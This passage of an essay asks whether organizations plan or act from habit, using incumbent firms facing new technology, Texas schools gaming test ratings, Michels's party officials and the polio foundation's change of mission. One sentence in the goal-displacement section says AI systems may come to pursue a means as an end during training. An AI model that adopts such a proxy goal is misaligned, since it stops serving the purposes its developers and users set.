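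Few companies acted early, even though the date of the drop in the visa limit had been in the law for years. They may have failed to plan ahead, but they had reasons to wait. Congress had raised the limit quickly when companies asked before, and in 2003 companies were using less than half of the available visas. Congress later added back only 20,000.

### Why some firms are faster

High stakes seem to help mainly because they justify paying someone to look for opportunities. Large companies usually have both more to gain and more specialists, but Zwick's cases in which an adviser died or relocated come close to isolating the specialist's effect. The company and its refund were much the same as before, and only the adviser had changed. Drax's new trader is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Companies with high stakes but no specialist often achieved little, as did those that needed visas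 but had no lobbyists.

A specialist also has to look in the right place to find a loophole. The black liquor credit began in a highway law, which a paper company's tax staff had little reason to study. Its use spread quickly once it appeared in a rival's financial disclosures and an analyst's note, which paper companies read. In an article from the Chicago Booth business school, the economist John Cochrane suggests that obscurity may even be useful to governments, because they can offer a tax break to the few who really care about it and count on everyone else not to work it out.

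A company may miss an opportunity because finding it was nobody's job, but still plan carefully in other areas. For example, a manufacturer that has never claimed a tax refund may set its prices with great care.

Competition does little to remove companies that miss refunds. The median refund was 0.4% of annual revenue and median operating earnings were 4.6%, so the refund came to about 9% of a year's earnings. Companies that carried the loss forward typically still recovered about two-thirds of the refund's value. Missing the refund therefore cost them around 3% of one year's earnings, and this could happen only after a year with a loss. As Alchian pointed out, a firm needs only positive profits to survive. Missing a refund is far less dangerous than missing a change in technology, and selection could take decades to eliminate firms that miss refunds.

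## Established firms when technology changes

A change in technology can destroy a company's whole business, so it is a good case for the lag test. Management researchers have described many large, capable companies that carried on much as before while newcomers took their markets. Kaplan and Henderson (2005) noted that the field had many explanations for this but no comprehensive theory. Some describe habits that outlast their usefulness, as the human taste for sugar has, while others describe companies that understood the change and had good reasons to move slowly.

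Established firms also cope well with many new technologies, so an explanation has to say which ones defeat them and why.

### When old skills lose their value

In 1986 the management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson argued that the outcome depends on what a new technology does to the skills firms already have. They followed the cement, airline and minicomputer industries from their beginnings to 1980. Established firms tended to introduce the breakthroughs that built on existing skills, while new firms tended to introduce those that made them obsolete. *Technology, innovation and management*, an online Open University course, describes these breakthroughs as enhancing or destroying a company's competencies. A better blade would enhance the competencies of a ceiling fan maker, while central air conditioning would destroy many of them because it depends on compressors and refrigerants.

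A firm can foresee a competence-destroying change and still fail, because it lacks the skills to compete or judges that acquiring them would cost more than the market is worth. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, which compares two breakthroughs in cancer drug research, argues that how easily a firm can get the new skills also matters. These failures therefore reveal little about whether firms plan or act from habit. We learn more from firms that had the skills and the money and still fell behind.

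### Old parts in a new arrangement

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) documents several such firms. An architectural innovation changes how a product's parts fit together but not the basic idea behind each part. Like a ceiling fan, a portable fan has a blade, a motor and a control, but their sizes and weights affect one another differently.

Henderson and Clark studied makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuits on silicon wafers by shining light through a patterned mask. They collected costs and sales for every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The core technologies hardly changed, but the arrangement of the parts changed four times, and each time a different company took the lead. The table gives shares of each generation's total sales up to 1986.

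| Generation of aligner | Leader's share | Share of the previous leader |
|---|---|---|
| Contact: the mask touches the wafer | Cobilt and Kasper, 61% together | – |
| Proximity: a small gap separates them | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanner: mirrors project the image | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First stepper: a lens projects it, one area at a time | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second stepper: larger lenses, realigned at each area | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

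In 1973 Kasper had about half the market for contact aligners, and it was the first company to sell one that could also expose a wafer with a gap between it and the mask. A contact aligner needs a gap only while the operator lines up the mask, because the mask touches the wafer during exposure. A proximity aligner keeps the gap during exposure, so the mechanism that sets it has to hold the mask at exactly the right height and exactly parallel to the wafer. Kasper made small changes to its old mechanism, which was not accurate enough for this, and customers rarely used the proximity mode.

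When customers complained, Kasper blamed errors in their wafer processing, which had been the main cause of trouble with contact aligners. When Canon brought out a much better machine, a team at Kasper judged it by the criteria for contact aligners and concluded that it was merely a copy of Kasper's own. Kasper's sales declined until it left the industry in 1981. GCA later made the same mistake and called Nikon's stepper a copy.

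Henderson and Clark argue that this happens because, once an industry settles on a standard design, firms stop asking how the parts should fit together and concentrate on improving each part. They organize their engineers by component, so the engineers mostly discuss the connections that mattered in the old design, and they learn which information they can safely ignore. Much of this is a cached plan built into the organization, and nobody needs to remember the reasons for it. For example, one carmaker's engineers had traditional methods for designing hoods that had always worked with ordinary steel, though no one knew quite why. When they used those methods with a new, thinner steel, the hood shook with the vibrations of the engine.

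Nearly all the leading aligner makers invested heavily in the next generation of machines, so they were not holding back to protect their old products. A company that wanted to delay would hardly pay to launch a poor version of the new machine. These firms did plan, but their habits had already filtered the information they used. Perkin-Elmer's engineers, for example, accurately forecast the progress of individual components but didn't see how better lenses and better light-sensitive coatings would together give steppers a decisive advantage.

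Kasper also had manufacturing problems and frequent changes of top management, and many of the interviews took place a decade or more after the events, when everyone knew who had won. Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of what they were looking for, so we can't use its four lost leads in a row to estimate how often leaders in other industries lose theirs.

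### Products that current customers don't want

The management scholar Clayton Christensen studied disk drives because their generations are short, which is also why geneticists study fruit flies. Drives shrank from 14 inches for mainframes to 8 for minicomputers, then to 5.25 and 3.5 for desktop computers and 2.5 for notebooks. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he argued that established firms led in every kind of new technology, even radical ones, when their existing customers wanted it. They failed at simpler drives that were at first useful only in new markets. A company that sold large drives to mainframe makers had no customers asking for small ones, so its small-drive projects lost funding to other projects. Shortform's *Case Studies in Innovation*, a summary of the book, describes the 2.5-inch drive as an exception, where an established firm won because its current customers wanted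 the product.

Christensen's history fits two explanations of why established firms kept listening to their best customers when technology changed. They may have been following a habit that usually works but fails when the profits move to people who are not yet customers. Or they may have made a reasoned decision that a small and uncertain market was not worth the investment.

Gans (2016), in *The Other Disruption*, distinguishes this demand-side problem from innovations that threaten the way a firm is organized, the kind Kasper faced. Managers' standard defense against the demand-side problem is to buy the newcomers, or to set up an independent unit to develop the new product and fold it into the main business later. Gans thinks this is harder than it sounds, because an independent unit doesn't have to serve the old customers, but someone eventually has to fit the two organizations together.

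Critics have doubted that Christensen's cases represent firms in general. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh point out that scholars had seldom tested the theory and that its original evidence came mainly from disk drives. They asked experts about 77 cases from Christensen's books and found that only seven fitted all four main parts of the theory. Collecting famous failures has the same problem Alchian identified with long-lived companies, because it doesn't show how many firms were in the same position and survived. It is better to start from a list of innovations and ask who introduced them. Chandy and Tellis (2000) did this in *The Incumbent's Curse?* for 93 radical innovations in consumer durables and office products, to question the belief that large established firms rarely produce any.

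Established disk-drive makers did lag, however. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, used a trade publication that covered 178 manufacturers worldwide over 23 years. Only about half of the major firms established in one generation of drives ever moved to the next, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

### Polaroid's belief in film

Polaroid struggled to adapt to digital photography, though not for lack of skill. Its cameras produced a finished print within minutes. It sold them at or below cost and made its money on the film. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) uses the company's response to digital photography to study how managers' beliefs affect a firm's ability to adapt.

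Polaroid started work on digital technology early. According to Davies's *Polaroid*, a set of lecture slides based on their study, the company set up a digital imaging group in 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory in 1986. It was spending more than 40% of its research budget on digital imaging by 1989 and about two-thirds by 1996. Gavetti writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind* that by 1993 the group had a working prototype of a megapixel camera for consumers, arguably the first. Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid PDC-2000* dates the prototype to 1992 and attributes its delayed launch partly to management. Polaroid announced the camera in March 1996, at a price of $3,000 to $5,000. A year later, established products still brought in more than 90% of revenue, and in 2001 the company went bankrupt.

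Polaroid's digital imaging group believed digital cameras were the future of photography. Senior managers objected that such cameras used no film. Davies quotes one manager as saying that in photography "all the money is in the software", by which he meant film. The National's *How Polaroid's deep faith in research helped lead to its downfall* (2021) describes a company flow chart from 1985 in which every kind of imaging leads to a single box, for instant prints. The senior managers prevailed, and the group had to work on a digital X-ray machine instead, which flopped. The managers had kept their old beliefs about how to make money even though the company's abilities had changed, which Gavetti calls cognitive inertia.

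The belief had some basis. The Christian Science Monitor's *Polaroid Waits for Research Payoff* reported in 1993 that Polaroid made little or nothing on its cameras and good profits on film. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the digital imaging division lost $190 million in one year in the mid-1990s, and a new chief executive then held back research money until he had reviewed parts of it. Managers who expected digital cameras to be as unprofitable as film cameras, with no film sales to make up for it, could have reached the same decision by careful reasoning.

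Still, for years people inside the company had been giving the managers reasons to reconsider. On Gavetti's account, the managers applied a rule about film cameras to a new product before anyone knew what rule held for it, and they don't seem to have looked for other ways to profit from it. Selling film had been a means of making money, but they came close to treating it as the company's purpose, so in the terms of the lag test, Polaroid planned toward a proxy.

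Polaroid's bankruptcy adds little to this evidence, because Kodak behaved differently and also filed for bankruptcy, in 2012. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, drew on internal documents covering half a century and found "limited evidence of inertia". From the 1980s Kodak had separate units for digital technology, sold several digital products, funded start-ups and bought firms with promising imaging technology. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025), in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*, describe how it also moved into copiers and pharmaceuticals. Digital photography may not have offered a film company enough profit to replace what it was losing, in which case Polaroid could have failed even if it had launched its camera in 1993.

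### Why a planner might wait

A company that already sells a product gains less from a new one than a newcomer does, because some of the new sales replace its own. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this replacement effect in 1962. Suppose a new product would earn *n* a year for *T* years, would take *c* a year from the profits of the company's old product, and would cost *S* to launch. Launching pays if

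(*n* − *c*) × *T* > *S*.

Suppose the new product would earn $50 million a year for five years and cost $100 million to launch. A newcomer has no old product, so *c* is zero and the newcomer would earn $250 million for its $100 million. An established firm that would lose $35 million a year on its old product would gain only $15 million a year, or $75 million in all, which is less than the launch cost, so it should not launch. It would look sluggish, although its managers had calculated correctly.

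If a rival is going to launch anyway, the old product will lose its $35 million a year whatever the established firm does, so that loss no longer counts against launching. If the two firms split the new product's profits, the established firm would earn $25 million a year, or $125 million in all, which is more than the launch costs. It would earn still more if moving first kept the rival out, a motive economists call preemption. Established firms therefore have one incentive to wait, to protect their old sales, and another to launch before their rivals. *Disruptive Timing*, a theoretical paper, adds that a newcomer can exploit this conflict by choosing when to enter, so that the established firm responds late or never.

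Igami estimated how strong these motives were when desktop computers switched from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers substituted one size for the other, and so how much a firm's new drives would take from sales of its old ones. Igami then calculated the profits each firm would earn with any number of competitors, and found the launch costs that best explained when firms had entered, switched or left. With these estimates, Igami simulated the industry again with one motive removed at a time. Splitting each established firm into two independent companies, one for old drives and one for new, removed the replacement effect and closed about half of the gap between established firms and newcomers. Without preemption, the gap would have been 59% wider. In the published version, Igami (2017) attributes at least 57% of the gap to the replacement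 effect.

This is the best evidence that much of what looks like habit could be rational delay, but the model assumes what we want to test. Its firms foresee demand and costs perfectly and form correct expectations about their rivals' decisions. These are strong assumptions, given how long power companies took to learn to bid. The result shows that planners with these incentives would have lagged about as much as the real firms did, but not that the real firms lagged for that reason.

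The estimated costs bear on habit more directly. Igami inferred them from firms' behavior, so if habit had slowed established firms down, it should appear as a high cost of switching. In the 2013 version, their cost was 1.99 in the model's units, against 4.60 for newcomers. This difference seems to count against habit, but the newcomers' figure includes the cost of entering the industry, and they could recover 4.00 of it by leaving. Igami suggests that only the remaining 0.60 may be the cost of innovating, which would mean that newcomers were better at innovation itself. On that reading, established firms did find the new technology harder, and they may have had the kind of trouble Kasper had.

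### How to tell habit from waiting

Internal forecasts are the most direct evidence, if managers made them before the decision. A firm that is waiting for good reasons should have estimated how much the new product would earn and how much it would take from the old one, and should have some idea of what would change its decision. If its own figures showed that launching would be profitable and it still didn't launch, habit or internal politics is the better explanation. The Polaroid flow chart is suggestive because it rests on the assumption that people will want prints, which was what was in doubt.

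Newcomers alone can't show which explanation is right, because they lack both the old product and the old habits, so both explanations predict that they will move sooner. A better test would use established firms whose old product doesn't compete with the new one. If the replacement effect causes the delay, these firms should move about as quickly as newcomers. Disk drives offer a rough version of this test. Igami chose the switch from 5.25 to 3.5 inches because both sizes went into desktop computers and competed directly. The 14-inch and 8-inch drives went into different kinds of computer, so a company moving from one to the other had less to lose, at least at first. Yet Igami writes that the other transitions went much the same way. The 57% therefore comes from a case where the replacement effect should be unusually strong, and Christensen's account may explain more of the delay elsewhere.

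When a firm sticks with its old products after waiting has clearly become unprofitable, this suggests that the delay is not a planned strategy. In the mid-1950s RCA's engineers built a prototype of a portable transistor radio, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony then entered the American market with radios that used technology licensed from RCA. Henderson and Clark report that RCA remained a follower even after Sony's success was obvious. By then RCA could no longer protect its older radios by staying out, since Sony was already selling the alternative. Xerox took almost eight years to answer its competitors' small copiers and lost half its market share while it did so. It was trying to respond for much of that time, which suggests that it had trouble with the new design rather than that it had decided to wait.

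A firm that is late to switch may also be right to keep its old technology. In Igami's model, the chance that an established firm would switch in a given year rose to 37% in 1988 and then fell to 1%, because about a dozen firms were already making the new drives and one more would not have earned back its costs. We should attribute a firm's failure to switch to habit only if switching would still have been profitable.

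Firms can also find it hard to tell at the time whether an old technology is finished. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) examines the unexpectedly long life of optical lithography, the use of light to print circuits. The first aligners could print features 15 to 20 microns wide, and by 1990 some machines could print features smaller than half a micron. Manufacturers had still not widely adopted the X-ray and electron-beam machines that were supposed to replace optical ones. A company that ignored those alternatives in the 1980s might have looked resistant to change, but it would have kept the better technology.

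## Goal displacement in organizations

Polaroid's attachment to film is an example of what sociologists call goal displacement, in which people adopt something as a means and later pursue it for its own sake. AI systems may also come to do this during training. The term covers both a clerk who applies a rule without thinking and a manager who schemes to hit a target, so we can't infer from evidence of goal displacement whether an organization is planning.

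### Merton's rule-followers

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of goal displacement in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). A bureaucracy needs reliable officials, so that citizens get the same treatment from any clerk and offices can count on one another. It therefore trains officials to follow rules and rewards compliance with promotions and a pension. In time the officials come to value compliance for itself and stop asking what a rule is for. When a case comes up that nobody foresaw when the rule was written, the same discipline that usually makes the office efficient leads officials to apply the rule even though doing so defeats its purpose.

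One of Merton's examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. US officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had not lived in the country for five years without a break. He had been away on Byrd's expedition, which took him to Antarctica on a ship flying the American flag.

Merton also borrowed a story about chickens that learn to come for food when a bell rings, and still come when the farmer rings it to slaughter them. The comparison may be unfair to the officials. A clerk might have seen that Balchen's case was absurd and still refused him, because following the rules was safest for the clerk's career. One test would be for a superior to offer to take responsibility for an exception. A clerk who was protecting a career should then approve the application, while one who had come to value the rule for itself should still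 object. Merton offered an argument with illustrations and did not run such tests.

He had already named this attitude "ritualism" in *Social Structure and Anomie* (Merton, 1938), where he wrote that every social group combines goals with rules about how people may pursue them. A ritualist gives up the goal but keeps following the rules. He called the reverse "innovation", in which someone keeps the goal but breaks the rules to reach it. A ritualistic organization is a good example of an adaptation-executor because it keeps its routines after losing their purpose. Its rules may have begun as somebody's plan, but they persist because superiors train and promote people who follow them.

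### Schools that exempted their weakest students

Organizations can also displace a goal deliberately. Bohte and Meier (2000), in *Goal displacement*, point out that the good a public agency does is hard to measure, so its overseers often count outputs instead, such as inspections or solved cases. Texas judged its schools largely by the percentage of students who passed standardized exams. Bohte and Meier found that school districts liberally exempted certain students to try to raise this figure, and that such cheating was associated with scarce resources and very demanding work. That association alone is hard to interpret, because districts with more demanding work may also have more students with a good reason to be exempt.

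Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, had a sharper test. They used the state's rating rules to work out which schools had the most to gain from exemptions between 1993 and 1998. Suppose 78 of a school's 100 students would pass, and the school needs a pass rate of 80% for a higher rating. It could teach two more students well enough to pass. Or it could exempt three students who would probably fail, which raises the rate to

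78 / 97 = 80.4%.

From 1994 the standard also applied separately to White, Hispanic, Black and economically disadvantaged students, so a school gaming the system should have exempted more students from whichever group was holding its rating down. Cullen and Reback found this pattern. In years when Black students lagged behind others at the same school, their exemption rate was up to 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. For Hispanic students the figure was up to 7%. Schools with strong incentives to exempt more students were also 11% more likely to increase the exempt share from one year to the next.

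These effects are moderate, as Cullen and Reback say. A group that did badly one year may also have included more students who really needed an exemption. Choi adds in *Included To Be Excluded* that Cullen and Reback's measure of incentives predicted whether exemptions rose, but not the number of exemptions.

Choi's own evidence comes from a 1999 rule change. Before then, students in special education could take the main exam without affecting their school's rating. When the state began to count their scores, exemptions rose sharply the same year. Comparing schools, Choi found that for every additional 10 percentage points of special education students in a school, the share of them taking the exam fell by 7 to 10 points. The students with the lowest past scores were the first to stop taking it. In 2001 the state banned most of these exemptions but introduced an alternative test that didn't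 count toward ratings. Schools gave low-scoring students that test instead, and participation in the main exam did not recover.

This looks like planning. A habit of exempting weak students would not have strengthened so suddenly in the year the scoring rule changed, or led schools to a different method when the state banned the old one. Exemptions followed the incentives of districts more closely than those of individual schools, so a fairly small number of district leaders may have made the decisions.

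In Merton's terms these administrators were innovators, because they kept the state's goal and bent the rules to reach it. They may not have valued the rating for its own sake either. A school with the lowest rating had to hold a public hearing and could eventually face closure. Choi cites earlier work by Deming and colleagues, which found that pressure from the Texas system affected schools at risk of that rating, while the chance of earning a higher one had no significant effect. So the administrators may have cared about pass rates only as a way to keep their schools open and their jobs safe. Choi also estimates that the same 10-point difference lowered special education students' high school graduation rate by 0.7 percentage points and their employment rate in their late twenties by 1.2 points.

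### Michels on party officials

The sociologist Robert Michels thought that even in a movement devoted to equality, paid officials would put their organization's survival above its purpose. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, the first socialist party with a million members. He belonged to the party from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024).

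Michels's *Oligarchy*, a selection from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, begins with groups small enough for members to control their leaders. Some early English trade unions filled posts by rotation or by drawing lots. In the first years of the Italian farm workers' movement, a representative could not negotiate over wages without a written authorization signed by every member. As organizations grew, running them came to require legal knowledge, bookkeeping and public speaking skills, so members handed the work to salaried specialists whom they could no longer supervise.

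These specialists had a lot to lose. The party ran a school in Berlin to train officials. Michels reports that of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labor movement, 49 got jobs in it as soon as they finished, and 40 went back to manual labor. He says people in that last group were apt to feel some resentment toward the party. Even Jacobin, which rejects much of his theory, agrees that workers who become full-time politicians usually stop being working class. Michels concluded that organization would leave "an indelible stamp of conservatism" on the most revolutionary party. Elsewhere in the book, he wrote that organization turns from a means into an end.

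Unlike ritualists, Michels's officials adapt when their positions are threatened. They give way to the members when a rival is gaining support, and they take over movements that they can't suppress. When young socialists began to organize, for example, the party and the unions set up a committee to guide them and gave them four of its twelve seats. Michels calls some of these concessions acts of foresight. An organization can therefore seem to be pursuing its own survival when the people who run it are only planning how to keep their jobs.

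Three years after the book came out, the party voted to fund Germany's part in the First World War, although it had long opposed such a war. Michels attributed the vote to an instinct for self-preservation, since the government could have suppressed the party if it had refused. But many of the party's members of parliament also believed that Germany was defending itself against Russia, so the vote is weak evidence for his theory.

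### A foundation that outlived its disease

Goal succession, in which an organization finds a new purpose after achieving its old one or giving up on it, is easy to confuse with ritualism because in both cases the organization outlives its original purpose. The standard example is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which President Franklin Roosevelt created in 1938 to fight polio. It collected tens of millions of small gifts through 3,100 local chapters and paid for the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine. A large trial showed in 1955 that the vaccine worked. In July 1958 the foundation announced that it would also take on birth defects and arthritis, and it still exists as the March of Dimes. A ritualistic foundation would have kept raising money only for polio as the patients disappeared.

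The sociologist David Sills made the foundation famous among students of organizations with *The Volunteers* (1957), the best-known study of the case. The book came out before the foundation announced its new mission, and it grew out of research that the foundation had commissioned to help plan its future.

*Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how thorough this planning was. In 1951, when Salk was only beginning work on a vaccine, the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself to the head of General Motors learning that his car would soon be obsolete. He hired an administrator, Melvin Glasser, to be "in charge of worrying" about the future. In early 1954 Gallup asked 2,000 people what else they might support, and researchers at Columbia University interviewed 234 chapter leaders and another 1,000 members of the public. Glasser drew up 28 criteria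 for a new program and identified 16 neglected problems. The leaders debated a short list in November 1956.

The March of Dimes clearly planned its move to a new disease. It writes in its own history that O'Connor had spent five years preparing the move, and Time's *Medicine* quotes him before the launch as saying that the plans were "many years in the making". An organization might well exaggerate its foresight afterward, but Dron (2025), in *Defining preventable birth defects*, found documents from the time in the foundation's archives that support these claims. In 1954, for example, Glasser told O'Connor that many donors gave out of "fantasy hope", and that a new program needed to offer at least a slight promise that research would someday solve the problem. The foundation was choosing its next disease before the results of the vaccine trial were in, and it did so by predicting how donors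 and volunteers would respond.

The plan's purpose is harder to establish. In an interview published by Columbia University Libraries (2006), the health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled that in April 1955 O'Connor had called mental health the country's greatest single problem and said the foundation was considering it. Lasker never learned why he changed his mind. Baghdady and Maddock's account of the 1956 debate suggests some reasons. The foundation's research had little to offer the mentally ill, the stigma of mental illness would put donors off, and volunteers would have had little to do. The foundation also rejected geriatrics, partly because O'Connor thought it wouldn't interest the chapters. Birth defects and arthritis suited the foundation's experience with viruses, rehabilitation and disabled children.

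The leaders thus chose a problem to fit the organization. Someone who cared only about public health might have done the same, because a charity does the most good where it has the right skills. O'Connor said that breaking up such an experienced organization would be a "criminal disservice" to Americans. But the surveys could show only whether the foundation would be able to continue, and nobody seems to have commissioned a study of whether the public's money would do more good elsewhere. The foundation planned carefully how to survive but largely assumed that it should, as we would expect of a planner with a drive to survive.

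The plan nearly failed. Donations fell for about ten years and did not return to their 1954 peak of $64 million until the 1980s. By 1959 chapters in half the states were insolvent. The leaders had misjudged how readily the public would move on from polio. Many people thought arthritis was a normal part of old age and knew little about birth defects, which families tended to hide. In 1964 the leaders corrected their mistake by giving up arthritis to concentrate on birth defects, and donations rose the next year for the first time in a decade.

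Other organizations may not change their purpose in this way. Glasser wrote that hundreds of American organizations had changed their functions, but that none had tried to do it by studying what the public would support and then what the country needed. Some may have drifted into new work or copied others, and survived because the work happened to attract money.

### Do organizations have a drive to survive?

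An organization may outlive its usefulness because it has a drive to survive, or for other reasons. These explanations predict different responses when someone removes the organization's reason for continuing.

| Why the organization continues | What should end it |
|---|---|
| Staff want to keep their jobs | Equally good jobs elsewhere |
| Leaders think it can still do useful work | Good evidence that another body would do the work better |
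| Outsiders keep paying for it | An end to the payments, without much of a fight |
| Its leaders and staff value its survival for itself | Only force or a lack of money |

The polio foundation's dealings over arthritis come close to a test. An existing charity, the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation, had proposed a merger. Its national officials agreed to one, but its local chapters voted to stay independent, citing differences in structure and methods. The chapters may have valued independence for itself, or they may have been right that the two organizations would work badly together. In 1964 O'Connor handed his arthritis program over to a strengthened version of the same charity. The handover is only weak evidence against a drive for size, because arthritis had failed to attract donors.

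The polio foundation's volunteers behaved differently from its leaders. Many still thought of it as "the Polio Foundation", and an unexpected number left when headquarters stopped paying for polio patients' care and merged chapters to save money. Donors had started leaving earlier. These people saw the foundation as a means of fighting polio. If the foundation had a drive to survive, it was strongest among the leaders at headquarters, as Michels would have expected.

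Many organizations close, and counts of closures are often used as an argument against such a drive. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman, in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), found that 148 of the 175 US federal agencies he studied from 1923 still existed in 1973. But David Lewis, in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), found that the government had terminated 62% of the agencies created since 1946. The figures differ partly because Kaufman started with agencies that had already survived until 1923, while Lewis also counted those that closed soon after they were created. Lewis found that changes in political control were a major cause of termination.

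Lewis's figure refutes the idea that agencies are immortal, but it is little evidence of whether they try to survive. A hostile Congress can abolish an agency that tries hard to survive, just as an animal can starve despite its hunger. The survival of Kaufman's agencies is also little evidence, because a legislature may keep funding an agency that makes no effort to persuade it.

Selection also makes a drive to survive look more typical than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one new organization in ten would do anything to continue, and that 2% of these close each year, compared with 10% of the rest. After 30 years about 55% of the determined ones remain and about 4% of the others, so the determined ones make up

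(0.1 × 0.545) / (0.1 × 0.545 + 0.9 × 0.042) ≈ 59%

of the survivors. No organization has changed its goals in this example. Someone who studied only old organizations might conclude, as Michels did, that organizations come to value survival as they age, when in fact the others have closed.

A more useful count would include only organizations that had finished their work, or could have, and still had money. Julius Rosenwald, who made a fortune from the retailer Sears, expected trustees to hold on to their endowments, so he required his charitable fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, so the trustees could have kept the fund open until 1957, but they closed it in 1948.

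## Deliberate and emergent strategy, and the Honda dispute

Historians could check the polio foundation's claims of foresight against letters its staff wrote at the time. More often, people judge whether an organization planned its success from its results or by asking its leaders years later. A consulting firm that studied Honda's entry into the American motorcycle market relied on the results, while a management scholar relied on the executives' memories. They reached opposite conclusions, and the argument went on for decades.

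### Deliberate and emergent strategies

The terms of the argument come from Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*. A strategy is deliberate if an organization carries it out as intended. It is emergent if the organization's actions form a consistent pattern that its leaders did not intend. Mintzberg and Waters treat these as the ends of a continuum and name eight types along it, listed here roughly from most deliberate to most emergent.

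| Type | Where the pattern comes from |
|---|---|
| Planned | Leaders set out precise intentions and enforce them |
| Entrepreneurial | One leader has a personal vision and can revise it |
| Ideological | Members share a vision and pursue it together |
| Umbrella | Leaders set limits or broad targets, and others decide within them |
| Process | Leaders choose the people and procedures, and others decide what to do |
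| Unconnected | One part of the organization goes its own way |
| Consensus | Members adjust to one another until they are all doing much the same |
| Imposed | Outsiders or circumstances leave little choice |

Leaders can have a deliberate strategy without foreseeing its results, because they only need to have intended the actions. An emergent strategy can also involve a lot of planning. Suppose a sales clerk predicts that a neglected product will sell, promotes it and is right. The strategy is emergent to head office, but the clerk planned it. "Emergent" therefore doesn't mean "selected", and we can't place a strategy on the continuum from deliberate to emergent without saying whose intentions we mean.

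### Honda as a planner

By the mid-1970s the British motorcycle industry was close to collapse, and the government commissioned a study, Boston Consulting Group's *Strategy alternatives for the British motorcycle industry* (1975). According to Mair's *Learning from Japan* (1999), the British share of the American market fell from 11% to 1% between 1968 and 1974, while the market more than doubled. By 1974 Japanese companies had 87% of the American market, and Honda alone had 43%.

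The consultants explained this by the "experience curve", the idea that a product's unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Suppose each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. A company that has made eight times as many motorcycles as its rival is three doublings ahead, so its unit cost is

0.8³ = 51%

of the rival's. On this account, Japanese makers built up huge volumes of small motorcycles at home in the 1950s. Their low costs let them break into foreign markets with small machines in the early 1960s, and they then repeated the process with larger ones.

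Boston Consulting Group had no figures for Honda's costs, so it used falling prices as a guide. Its evidence of intent was also thin. It described a Japanese "marketing philosophy" of putting sales volume first, and supported this with a personnel director's remark that prospective dealers had to answer questions about their share of the local market.

Costs fall with volume whether or not anyone planned it, so a company that had grown by luck would have moved down the same cost curve. A market leader will probably have large volumes, competitive costs and products that suit its customers, because a company without them would be unlikely to lead. Finding them therefore does little to show whether the company planned its success or was lucky. The consultants also wrote only two short passages about how Honda had entered America. A Harvard Business School case study based on their report added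 much more detail and made Honda appear to have followed a clear plan from the start.

### Honda as a lucky beginner

In 1984 the management scholar Richard Pascale published interviews with the executives who had opened Honda's American business. Their leader, Kihachiro Kawashima, told him that they had "no strategy other than the idea of seeing if we could sell something". Kawashima had toured five American cities in 1958 and come back with a rough target of 10% of US motorcycle imports. His boss, Takeo Fujisawa, who ran the business side of Honda, authorized $1 million and did not discuss profits or deadlines.

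*Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda* (Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, 2016) combines these interviews with newer ones and with company records. Kawashima's team arrived in Los Angeles in June 1959 with 300 motorcycles: 50cc Super Cubs, 125cc Benlys, and 250cc and 350cc Dreams. The company expected the larger machines to sell best. By September the team had sold eight Dreams. In the spring of 1960 about 40 dealers were selling 100 motorcycles a month for Honda, mostly the larger models. Then customers began to report oil leaks and failing clutches in the machines, which Honda had not designed for the way Americans rode.

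Kawashima recalled the faulty models. That left him with the Super Cub, which motorcycle dealers had shown little interest in, so his team took it to sporting goods stores, hardware stores and lawn-mower repair shops. Honda's American sales rose from 1,315 motorcycles in 1960 to 227,600 in 1965. Even the slogan "You meet the nicest people on a Honda" dates only from 1963, when Super Cub sales were already climbing. Kawashima had preferred a different campaign until his director of sales persuaded him.

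Pascale concluded that Honda stumbled into its success and then learned from it quickly. But the executives' story doesn't belong at the emergent end of the continuum. Fujisawa chose the country, put Kawashima in charge, approved the budget, and left the rest to him. Mintzberg and Waters would call this an umbrella or a process strategy.

### The replies

Mintzberg (1996) collected the main contributions to the dispute in *The "Honda Effect" Revisited* for the California Management Review. He thought the consultants had misled managers by implying that strategies like Honda's come from analysis in an office. Honda's managers had learned what would sell because they were there in person and were open to surprises in the market. He had argued earlier that a proper planning process would have ruled out the small motorcycle at the start.

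Michael Goold, who co-wrote the report, replied that the government had asked how to help an industry in crisis, not how Honda had formed its strategy. Classic Bike Hub's *Boston Consulting Group’s Report* says one option the consultants offered was to build 15,000 to 20,000 specialist motorcycles a year and sell them for 30 to 40% more than Japanese ones. Goold argued that nearly bankrupt manufacturers couldn't afford to try one model after another to see what worked. He accepted that analysis is better for testing strategies than for thinking of them.

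Pascale argued that companies learn first and then turn a lucky find into a formal strategy. He thought Honda came to see small engines as its special strength only after the engines had succeeded. Richard Rumelt, who had written a teaching case from the consultants' report, thought neither side had enough evidence, because the consultants' data could not prove intent and Pascale's could not rule out a coherent logic behind Honda's expansion between 1960 and 1980.

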